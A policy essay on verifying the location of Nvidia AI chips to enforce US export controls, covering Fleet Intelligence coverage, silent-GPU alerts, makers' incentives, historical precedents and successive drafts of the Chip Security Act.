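Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that chipmakers had sold AI chips worldwide with a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounted for over 60% of that, or at least 9 million. If Nvidia's total kept growing 2.3-fold a year, a rate Epoch AI estimated from past sales, it would have reached about 19 million by the end of November 2026.

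The 100,000 GPUs would make up about 0.5% of Nvidia's total if they were all H100s, and about 1.3% if they were all B300s, a Blackwell model with roughly 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. Epoch AI's estimate counts chips sold, including some that have since failed, and Nvidia's figure is a minimum, but both would have to be badly wrong for coverage to be near 10%.

A low worldwide share wouldn't matter much for export controls if the tool covered the chips most likely to be shipped to China. Most American data centres are unlikely to ship their GPUs there, and a regulator could reasonably ignore them. Coverage in places such as Malaysia and Singapore matters more, but Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown by country, so the share of GPUs enrolled there could be much higher or lower than 1%. Lambda, one of the early customers Nvidia names, is American.

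### Smugglers do not volunteer

Suppose data centres in one country hold 200,000 Nvidia GPUs, and smugglers plan to send 20,000 of them to China. Owners who are not smugglers voluntarily enrol 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence. Half the country's GPUs are then enrolled, but the tool will detect none of the smuggled ones.

Voluntary enrolment still helps in an indirect way, because it narrows the search:

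| GPUs enrolled by honest owners | GPUs not enrolled | Share of those that smugglers plan to divert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 160,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

An inspector who visited owners of unenrolled GPUs at random would have much better odds in the last row. But the inspector would need to know who those owners were, and even Nvidia doesn't always know that.

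A requirement forces a smuggler to choose between enrolling and staying out, which attracts attention. A shell company unknown to Nvidia can easily stay out, but a cloud company set up as a front would find that harder because it buys in bulk and needs Nvidia's goodwill. It could enrol all its GPUs, let BIS audit them, and later unenrol some, claiming it had retired them. This is riskier than never enrolling, because Nvidia would have a record of each GPU and the date of its last report. That record alone makes the November requirement an improvement on the voluntary scheme, provided somebody follows up when a GPU stops reporting.

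### The silent chip

A GPU that stops reporting may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. The lack of reports alone doesn't show which, but the circumstances can help to tell these cases apart.

| Why the GPU is silent | What the verifier sees | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Still in its box | No first report after the sale | A visit to the warehouse |
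| Idle and switched off | A whole server stops, perhaps after light use | Switching it on |
| Broken | One GPU stops while others in the server continue | A repair record, or the returned part |
| Cut off from the network | Every server at a site stops at once | Restoring the connection, or a visit |
| Kept offline for security | It never reports | An inspection on site |
| Sold lawfully | It stops, then may report for another company | The new owner's records |
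| Diverted | Several servers stop for good | A visit that fails to find them |

The agent has an offline mode that writes its readings to a file, which a secure site could give to an auditor. The owner could edit the file, so it would prove little by itself. An auditor would want each GPU to sign a fresh random number while somebody watched.

GPUs that go silent for ordinary reasons could easily outnumber those that have been smuggled. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are enrolled, 1% are out of contact on any given day because of ordinary problems, and a smuggler has just removed 200. The verifier sees 1,200 silent GPUs, of which one in six is on its way to China. If it waits 30 days and nine-tenths of the ordinary problems clear up, 300 GPUs are still silent, and two in three of them were smuggled.

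The 30-day wait makes the alert far more reliable but gives smugglers a month before it goes out. US prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Exame. With a 30-day wait, the alert might have come after most of those shipments had left. The verifier could wait less when many servers from one delivery stop together, and longer for a single GPU, because smugglers have little reason to move GPUs one at a time.

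If a company reported planned shutdowns in advance, the verifier wouldn't have to ask about them, and any other GPUs that stopped responding would deserve more attention. A smuggler could report a false shutdown, but he would be giving the verifier a date when the GPUs should be back.

Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after delivery, so it could follow up when a GPU stops reporting. It hasn't published how many GPUs have stopped reporting, how many visits followed, or whether any visit found that chips had been diverted. Those numbers, unlike the number of GPUs enrolled, would show whether Fleet Intelligence has any effect on smuggling. Enrollment would rise just as quickly if every enrolled GPU belonged to an honest company.

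### How quickly new chips could change the total

Coverage could rise quickly even if nobody touched the chips already in use, because the stock is growing so fast. Suppose that the stock grows g-fold each year, that every chip sold after a certain date has the mechanism, and that nobody retires old chips. After t years the stock is g<sup>t</sup> times its original size, and the original chips are the only ones without the mechanism. The uncovered share is therefore

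1 ÷ g<sup>t</sup> = g<sup>−t</sup>.

| Annual growth of the stock | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's growth rate for the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips. The last row uses its higher estimate, which covers AI chips from all makers since 2022. Growth of 1.5-fold would be a sharp slowdown, which might happen if data centres couldn't get enough electricity.

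These are shares of computing power, not of chips. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is faster than the last. If capacity grew 2.3-fold in a year and each new chip were twice as fast as the average old one, the number of chips would grow only 1.65-fold. The chips without the mechanism would then have 43% of the computing power but make up 61% of the chips. Computing power matters more to a government worried about what AI models China can train, while the number of chips determines how much work inspectors have.

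If owners retired a tenth of the old chips each year and the total still grew 2.3-fold annually, the uncovered share after three years would be 6% instead of 8%. But an owner who no longer wants an H100 may sell it rather than retire it, possibly to a smuggler.

The falling percentage can also be misleading, because the number of uncovered chips doesn't fall. In the simple model, if 10 million H100-equivalents lack the mechanism on the starting date, 10 million still lack it three years later. If the start were delayed by a year while the stock grew 2.3-fold, 23 million would permanently lack it instead.

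The assumption that every new chip has the mechanism matters most. If only a share c of new chips has it, the uncovered share after t years is

1 − c × (1 − g<sup>−t</sup>).

Suppose non-US neoclouds bought a fifth of Nvidia's new GPUs, and only those GPUs had to report. At 2.3-fold annual growth, 82% of all GPUs would still be uncovered after three years, and the uncovered share could never fall below 80%. Nvidia could defend this low coverage if the fifth included nearly all the GPUs at risk of diversion, but its case would be much weaker if smugglers had switched to buyers that weren't neoclouds.

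Unlike a mechanism in silicon, Fleet Intelligence doesn't have to wait for older chips to be replaced. According to its documentation, the agent supports GPUs as old as the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper, so a neocloud could enrol most of its existing fleet in days. Replacement matters more for the integrity check, which needs Blackwell or newer chips.

Growth in the countries of most concern may also have stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, says Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia after the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November. Nobody knows whether the halt is temporary, according to the article. Without new chips, g is 1 and turnover adds no coverage. Coverage in those countries would then have to come from installing the agent on GPUs already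 there.

### Chips beyond reach

Chips already smuggled into China are the clearest gap in coverage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Their owners have strong reasons to refuse to install an agent or a firmware update, and Nvidia can't threaten to cut them off because they aren't official customers. A mechanism introduced now could limit how many more chips are smuggled in, but it won't locate or stop the ones already there.

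Nvidia's tool also doesn't cover other companies' chips. Google and Amazon make a large share of the world's AI chips, but they keep most of them in their own data centres, where diversion is less of a worry. No American company signs the firmware on Chinese-made chips, and US export controls can't make Chinese buyers install anything on them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, though actual shipments may have been quite different. Each 910C has somewhat less capacity than an H100, so that many would have less total capacity than the estimated stock of smuggled Nvidia chips, but Huawei could add a similar number every year.

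A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. According to Tom's Hardware, many Chinese AI developers rent computing from data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. One Singapore company, Aolani, had a deal to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Large providers serve Chinese companies too. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the US announced new export rules in January 2025, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds.

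A GPU located in Singapore and rented to ByteDance would pass every location check. Its power readings might suggest a large training run, but nothing the GPU can report would identify the customer. The company renting it out may know this. Commerce's November rule deals with rentals separately, by making cloud companies account for who their customers are.

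## Why makers and buyers leave the mechanisms out or switched off

When a smuggler buys GPUs through a shell company, Nvidia has normally been paid long before the GPUs reach China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A location check that prevented such a sale would cost Nvidia revenue, while most of the benefit would go to the US government.

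Scarcity weakens this explanation. For much of the AI boom, Nvidia could sell every data-centre GPU its suppliers could make. Refusing a smuggler costs Nvidia very little if another customer is waiting. The temptation to sell to smugglers grows when supply catches up with demand, and it is always stronger for a reseller, who may have no other buyer for a particular shipment.

| Party | What a location check costs it | What it gains | If a chip is diverted | If an alert is wrong |
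|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Software, staff and perhaps sales | Goodwill in Washington | It keeps the revenue but risks new export limits | It has an angry customer |
| Reseller | Paperwork and perhaps sales | Very little | It keeps the revenue but risks prosecution if it knew | It has an angry customer |
| Honest owner | Installation, and data it would rather keep private | Help in finding stolen chips, perhaps faster export approvals | It loses nothing unless the chip was its own | It faces an investigation and may lose supplies |
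| Smuggler | Its business | Nothing | It makes a profit but risks prison | Not applicable |
| US government | Following up alerts | Leads on smuggling | Its policy fails | An ally complains |

Honest owners have little reason to volunteer. A cloud company can already tell that a server has been stolen by checking the rack, and enrolling would give it more work. If it enrolled 10,000 GPUs and one in 1,000 set off a false alert each year, it would have to answer ten extra enquiries a year.

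Nvidia has also resisted obligations unrelated to the hardware. In January 2026 officials were drafting conditions for exports of its H200 chip to China, including a requirement that sellers know who their cloud customers are. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor, says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called this requirement a deal-killer. Officials also wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands. BIS said agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions. Since Nvidia objected to identifying customers, it would probably also object to tracking their chips, regardless of the cost.

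### Penalties and the value of not knowing

A large enough penalty would give makers a reason to prevent diversion. In the 12 months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the smuggling of semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that came from two companies that don't sell AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, had to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million.

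Applied's penalty was twice the value of the goods. Suppose a GPU maker were penalized at the same rate for 10,000 diverted GPUs that it had sold for $30,000 each, at a profit of $20,000 each. It would have made $200 million and would owe $600 million if caught. The expected penalty would exceed the profit only if the chance of being caught were above one in three. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty would be $60 million.

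Even this overstates the threat to Nvidia, because Applied shipped the equipment itself. A maker that sells lawfully to a company in Malaysia is generally not liable if that company later sends the GPUs to China without the maker's knowledge. One theme of ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a discussion of the November 2026 export rule, is that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment". The French bank pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, which made other banks take sanctions much more seriously.

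Making liability depend on knowledge discourages location checks. A maker that never checks where its GPUs are can say it didn't know they had moved, but it can't say so after its own server has flagged 500 of them. US export rules partly address this by treating wilful avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove the avoidance. A legislature could remove the disincentive by protecting makers that report alerts promptly, or by penalising makers that don't check.

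Responsibility at Nvidia was also unclear. After lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang and Teter separately in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that each had placed responsibility elsewhere and that the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Teter also didn't know of any checks on licensed H200s after their delivery to China, although Nvidia had received internal reports of possible diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. These accounts come from lawmakers critical of Nvidia, who were summarizing closed interviews. But CBS News reported that Nvidia had just created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to Huang and the board, which suggests that the company saw a gap too.

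### Two makers and a lost sale

A maker that wanted to install a location check might still hold back for fear of losing business to competitors. Suppose makers A and B each earn 10 units of money from foreign sales, and building and running the check costs a maker 1 unit. If only one installs it, wary customers take 3 units of business to the other. If both install it, those customers can't avoid it by switching, smuggling falls, and the government relaxes its export limits, which is worth 2 units to each maker.

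| | B installs the check | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs the check** | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A leaves it out** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by leaving the check out: 13 instead of 11 if B installs it, and 10 instead of 6 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice. This creates a collective-action problem in which both leave the check out and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 11 each if both had installed it.

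A fine of more than 4 for leaving the check out, or a reward of more than 4 for installing it, would reverse the decision. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, favours rewarding makers whose chips have the security features with wider access to foreign markets. BIS tried something similar in January 2025 by making one type of bulk export authorisation depend on the buyer's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. The Trump administration later dropped the framework that contained this condition.

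The table only partly fits the actual market. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity, and many customers have written their software for its chips, so few of them could move quickly to its American rival AMD. If A acted alone and no customers left, it would lose only the cost of the check. If the government also relaxed its limits for A without waiting for B, A would earn 11 (10 − 1 + 2) instead of 10. A company as dominant as Nvidia could plausibly get such a deal.

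Nvidia's behaviour in late 2026 looks more like this than like the two-maker trap. It announced a requirement for foreign neoclouds without waiting for AMD, in the week that Congress was to question Huang. The Standard noted that the announcement could address some of the lawmakers' concerns. Doing nothing had become riskier for Nvidia, because Congress might pass a law it liked less.

Nvidia probably worries most about competition from Huawei, which no American law could force to install the mechanisms. A mandate would put Nvidia and AMD on equal terms but leave both exposed to Huawei. According to Transformer, Nvidia's worries about backdoors and tracking are both about overseas customers losing trust in its chips. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia turned to Asian neoclouds and China because it feared depending on too few buyers.

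### Whether the checks are feasible

Makers have mostly explained their opposition in technical terms. On 3 March 2026 John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, said the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA 2026). In an earlier letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, technology trade associations including CCIA and SIA had asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with government and industry experts before requiring it.

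"Infeasible" could mean that nobody can build a location check, that it won't work for every chip and data centre, or that a smuggler can easily fool it. The evidence is strongest against the first of these claims. According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staffers told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that locating its chips couldn't be done and would take entirely new technology. By that December, Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the main methods as relatively mature and already in use.

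Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives essentially answered, "yes, of course we can do it". He also said he hadn't asked the more interesting question of why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily. His account doesn't necessarily conflict with the staffers', since an engineer and a lobbyist from the same company may give different answers.

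The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This admission is limited, because software that can be developed may still work badly in practice.

It is less certain whether the check works everywhere. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, partly because a location means little without knowing who is using the server. GPUs rented to ByteDance in Singapore show that the point about users is correct, but it only limits what a location can prove. An exporter also doesn't need to track GPUs in real time, because one valid reply a week would be enough to notice that a delivery had gone missing.

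SIA's word "untested" was fair in March 2026 and largely still is, because nobody has published results from a large deployment with dishonest owners. The trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before a mandate. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide that validation. Pilots would resolve this. For example, Nvidia could test its tool on 50,000 GPUs in several countries, hire people to try to fool it, and publish how many GPUs with honest owners failed the test.

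Spoofing is the most serious technical objection. Nvidia told the staffers that tracking would be easy to fake, and an owner who controls the server has ways to try. But IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion costs them enough. Smugglers make less money if they have to keep a GPU's key in Singapore, or leave working machines there to respond to checks in place of missing ones.

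Nvidia also argues that the known diversion is insignificant. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that what authorities and the media had found was "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. If so, even a cheap check would hardly be worth the trouble. But that claim leaves out diversion nobody has found. Epoch AI's median estimate, which tries to include undetected smuggling, is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

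### What a location check costs

The most thorough cost comparison comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In September 2026 its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of ways to enforce export controls by locating chips. Feldgoise explained the method to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

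The researchers compared five kinds of check: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and timed pings. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

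They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two that passed, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular estimate of, say, an inspector's salary. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so a mistake in its structure could affect every one. Nobody has yet measured how many smuggled chips a real ping system detects.

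Chips found per dollar is also only one way to compare the methods. Suppose pings find 100 diverted chips for $1 million, or $10,000 a chip, and inspections find 400 for $10 million, or $25,000 a chip. Pings are the better value, but a government that used only pings would miss 300 chips it could have found for less than their purchase price. Feldgoise and his colleagues accept that pings have serious limitations and recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up alerts. They also say that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

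In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is about the price of 33 GPUs at $30,000 each. A global system would surely cost more, because someone would have to answer customers' complaints and send people to look for GPUs that don't respond. Even at 50 times the estimate, the cost would be small compared with the sales at stake.

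So the direct cost doesn't explain why makers held back for years. They could instead be worried about losing customers, taking on new liability and setting a precedent of accepting government control. Pings would also shift the expense from taxpayers, who pay when BIS visits a data centre, to Nvidia, which would pay for a ping server. The cheapest method for the country can therefore still cost the maker more than it pays now.

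### Restrictions that companies did adopt

If incentives are the main obstacle, companies should adopt controls readily when they benefit from them. Google reportedly did so with its in-house AI chips, which run mostly in its own data centres. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google tracks the chips' location, and Google didn't respond to the request for comment. If the report is right, Google paid for the tracking but would also have suffered from losing the chips, and it had no foreign buyer to deter. However, Google's system doesn't have to resist a dishonest owner, so it shows little about whether tracking would work against smugglers.

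Nvidia itself restricted what buyers could do with its chips in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, so it released a card whose software recognised a common kind of mining and halved the mining speed. It also began selling separate cards for miners. No law required the limit, but it pleased gamers and protected a product line. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and miners later found other ways around it. Nvidia shipped an imperfect control when it expected to benefit, which makes its insistence on proven technology for export controls less convincing.

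Phone locks are the closest precedent for an optional feature becoming a legal requirement. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops a thief from erasing and reusing an iPhone without the owner's password. Owners had to switch on a related feature to get it, but a year later Apple turned that feature on by default for people who signed in to its cloud service. A California law signed in August 2014 required smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have such a lock and to prompt buyers to enable it during set-up.

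The wireless industry had resisted kill switches. Its trade association, CTIA, warned that hackers could use them to disable the phones of whole groups of customers, including emergency services. Phone companies also earned money from insurance against theft. William Duckworth of Creighton University estimated in 2014 that kill switches could save American consumers $2.6 billion a year, mostly in insurance premiums. CTIA announced a voluntary industry commitment in April 2014, while legislatures were considering mandates. It also signed the trade associations' letter against compulsory chip tracking.

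Officials in three cities credited the lock with reducing theft. In February 2015 they reported that iPhone thefts had fallen 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the 12 months after Apple introduced it, and that smartphone theft in London had halved. But the officials had campaigned for locks, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a lock from better policing or a general fall in crime.

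Earlier figures from the same campaign are better evidence because they include another brand:

| Change in robberies, six months after the lock compared with six months before | iPhones | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −38% | +12% |
| London | −24% | +3% |

A general fall in crime would probably have reduced robberies of both brands. The difference suggests that the lock worked, but also that some thieves switched to Samsung phones. The same could happen with GPUs if one maker's chips reported their location and another's didn't.

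Apple turned the lock on by default at the end of the 12 months that the officials measured, and California's requirement came later. The reported falls therefore mostly reflect the optional lock and can't show how much the default or the law added.

Phone theft has since risen again in London, even though almost every new phone has a lock. Police there recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from 64,000 the year before. Thieves can sell locked phones for parts or ship them abroad, and police have traced many to China. A smuggled GPU is worth far more working than as parts. A mechanism that disabled it might therefore deter smugglers better than a phone lock deters thieves, but a location report wouldn't disable it.

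The most important difference is that phone owners benefit from the lock. They are the victims of theft, so defaults and laws pushed makers towards something their customers already valued. The owner of a diverted GPU, by contrast, is often the smuggler. Honest GPU owners may accept tracking, but few have reason to demand it, and turning it on by default will not stop dishonest owners if they can switch it off.

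### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

In November 2026 industry executives said that tracking rules would discourage export deals, and trade groups warned that Chinese competitors would gain more of the world market (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*). DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American control over the technology appear to be deepening. On this view, the same software drives away more customers once Washington requires it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that carelessly designed policies could erode trust in US chips.

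Opponents can point to satellites as a precedent. In 1998, after an investigation into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the export rules for munitions. From March 1999, American makers needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. European manufacturers began advertising satellites with no controlled American parts.

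The US share of the market did fall. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put it at an average of 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, has cited a drop from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The two sources measure the market differently, and the association's comparison starts four years before the new rule, so it includes losses that the rule can't have caused.

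Buyers typically order only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can move the annual share by ten points or more. A fall that lasted several years is too large to be chance, but it could have causes other than the rule. European makers merged into stronger companies around 2000, the euro was weak until late 2002, and orders slumped after the telecoms crash. The rule probably cost American makers some sales, though the market shares don't show how many. Congress evidently found the complaint persuasive, because it allowed the government to relax the rule in 2013.

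Satellite makers also had difficulty avoiding American suppliers. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics company, agreed to an $8 million settlement over unlicensed exports. Some of its parts had gone into European satellites sold as free of controlled components.

The comparison with GPUs is weaker than opponents suggest. The satellite rule delayed sales and restricted conversations between engineers, while a location check happens after delivery and takes milliseconds. Satellite buyers could also get a comparable product from Europe. A company that wants 100,000 advanced AI chips has few alternatives to American designs, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that China currently can't meet global demand. Advanced GPUs already need export licences in many countries, so buyers there have to choose between accepting a chip with conditions and facing a long wait or getting no chip.

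The behaviour of two large Gulf buyers supports this reply. Humain and G42 accepted security and reporting requirements in return for their Blackwell chips, but they might have been less willing if Huawei could have delivered similar chips on time. The opponents' argument will therefore become stronger if Chinese production improves, and a mandate that reduces sales only slightly in 2027 could reduce them much more in 2032.

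Six companies that support a mandate predicted in a letter to congressional leaders that the Chip Security Act would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Officials who can check where chips are may well approve exports more quickly, but nothing guarantees it, so a maker could install the location check, lose some customers and still wait months for a licence.

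Some supporters would also profit from the requirement. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* praises Congress for pursuing the bill and predicts that location verification would be the main way to comply. GeoComply, known for verifying the locations of online gamblers, now offers a similar service to exporters, and its *Location verification for export controls* invites chip companies to book a demonstration. The firm's knowledge of how people fake their locations is relevant, and its financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. But it would gain from a law that made every exporter buy a location service, even if the service caught no smugglers. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest, since it profits from selling chips even if they are later moved elsewhere.

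## Making the mechanisms compulsory by law

The US government could use existing law to make Nvidia check where its chips are. Advanced chips already need an export licence for many destinations, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, as it did for Humain and G42. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on business, because exporters have no presumption of getting a licence.

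The Chip Security Act would oblige Commerce to require a check even if its officials preferred not to. How strictly the act would bind them depends on its wording, which has changed several times since 2025.

### Who would decide what

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Foster and six other members from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version, which the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) lists as S. 1705. In late June 2026, Huizenga filed a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would divide authority as follows.

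| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which mechanisms qualify | Commerce | They must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip |
| Whether the rules differ by region or company | Commerce | National security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion |
| How to apply the mechanism | Whoever exports or transfers the chip | Commerce's rules |
| Who must notify BIS of a failed check | Commerce, in its final rule | It may leave this duty out |
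| Whether to keep a register of chips and users | Commerce | None; the register is optional |
| Whether to require stronger mechanisms later | Commerce | It must first study them |
| Whether to waive the requirements | Commerce | Three findings and 30 days' notice to Congress |

Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, and also companies, researchers and the public. Foreign buyers may also take part in that process indirectly. In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and its general counsel then described their position to US agencies, according to a House committee summary cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

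The amendment attaches the requirement to the chip rather than to a named company, but CBO expects BIS to impose it on exporters. An exporter other than Nvidia, such as a server maker or reseller, would need Nvidia's help to use any function inside the chip. The requirement would also apply to an owner abroad who sold a GPU to another company in the same country, because export law treats a change of user as a transfer. It would exempt companies that make chips but don't design them, such as TSMC in Taiwan.

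The amendment does not specify who would run the server that times a chip's replies, or who would see the results. BIS might hear only about failures, or nothing at all unless it asked. But it would have broad power to ask. The original bill let Commerce demand records from licence holders, and the amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. A guard company at a Malaysian data centre could therefore receive a request, although BIS might struggle to enforce it there.

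Owners would have little recourse in court. The amendment applies two sections of the Export Control Reform Act to the new requirements. One generally keeps licensing information confidential, and the other exempts them from ordinary judicial review. An owner who thought Commerce had chosen an unreliable mechanism or misread its results would mostly have to persuade Commerce.

### How inspections came to count

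The *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, gave Commerce 180 days to require exporters to equip each chip with a mechanism that verifies its location. Two months later, a redraft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), extended the deadline to one year and listed on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions.

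| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| On-site audits | Not enough by themselves | Listed as a mechanism | Listed as a mechanism | Listed as a mechanism |
| What exporters or others report to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The same, if Commerce requires it |
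| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | "Shall" | "May" | "May" |

Under the June amendment, Commerce could accept any of four kinds of evidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The first is ping-based location verification, and the second is periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Third, an American company that keeps secure control of its chips abroad could periodically certify that it still has them all. The fourth is any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

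A company could therefore comply without using any function in the chip. Commerce might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company for its data centre in Johor, and a yearly audit of a local competitor. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would then remain optional, even though the Act made inspections compulsory.

Rehman objects that the bill only calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits the owner knows about months ahead. Rehman has no legal training, as the post makes clear, but the quoted wording supports the point. Under that wording, Commerce could require short notice in its rules but would not have to.

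The change in what people must report may matter as much as the change in what counts. Under the original bill, a licence holder had to report only after receiving credible information of a problem, so a company that never looked would seldom have anything to report. Under the committee version, the lack of a good result triggered a report. If exporters had a million covered GPUs abroad and 1% were out of contact on a given day, BIS could get 10,000 reports, or perhaps 1,000 if most ordinary faults cleared up first. The committee version allowed for such faults by giving people a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

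CBO estimated that the committee version would add work for about ten BIS employees and cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. Ten people couldn't also investigate a thousand silent GPUs a month in several countries, so most of those investigations wouldn't happen unless companies did them.

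In June, the amendment let Commerce decide whether to impose the duty to report. The committee version required a final rule that "includes" the duty, while the amendment calls for one that "may include" it. If Commerce left it out, a company could run the required check, learn that 500 GPUs had stopped responding, and have no duty under the Act to tell BIS. Other export rules might still require the company to act on what it knew.

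The amendment also gives Commerce discretion over the main requirement. The committee version required exporters to secure their chips "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the amendment, the requirement applies to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce will already have sent to Congress, so Commerce largely sets the standard itself. Weak recommendations could lead to a weak requirement.

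Even so, Commerce would find it hard to recommend nothing. Both versions of the Act refer to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. In March 2026, when the industry called location checks untested, Nvidia had not yet released Fleet Intelligence for general use. It has since done so, which makes it much harder to argue that no feasible technique exists.

### The clause on kill switches

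The May 2025 bill had no clause on kill switches. The July 2025 draft added one, and the June 2026 amendment keeps it. Under the clause, nothing in the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An operating licence would also fit that description, since a chip without a valid licence stops or slows down.

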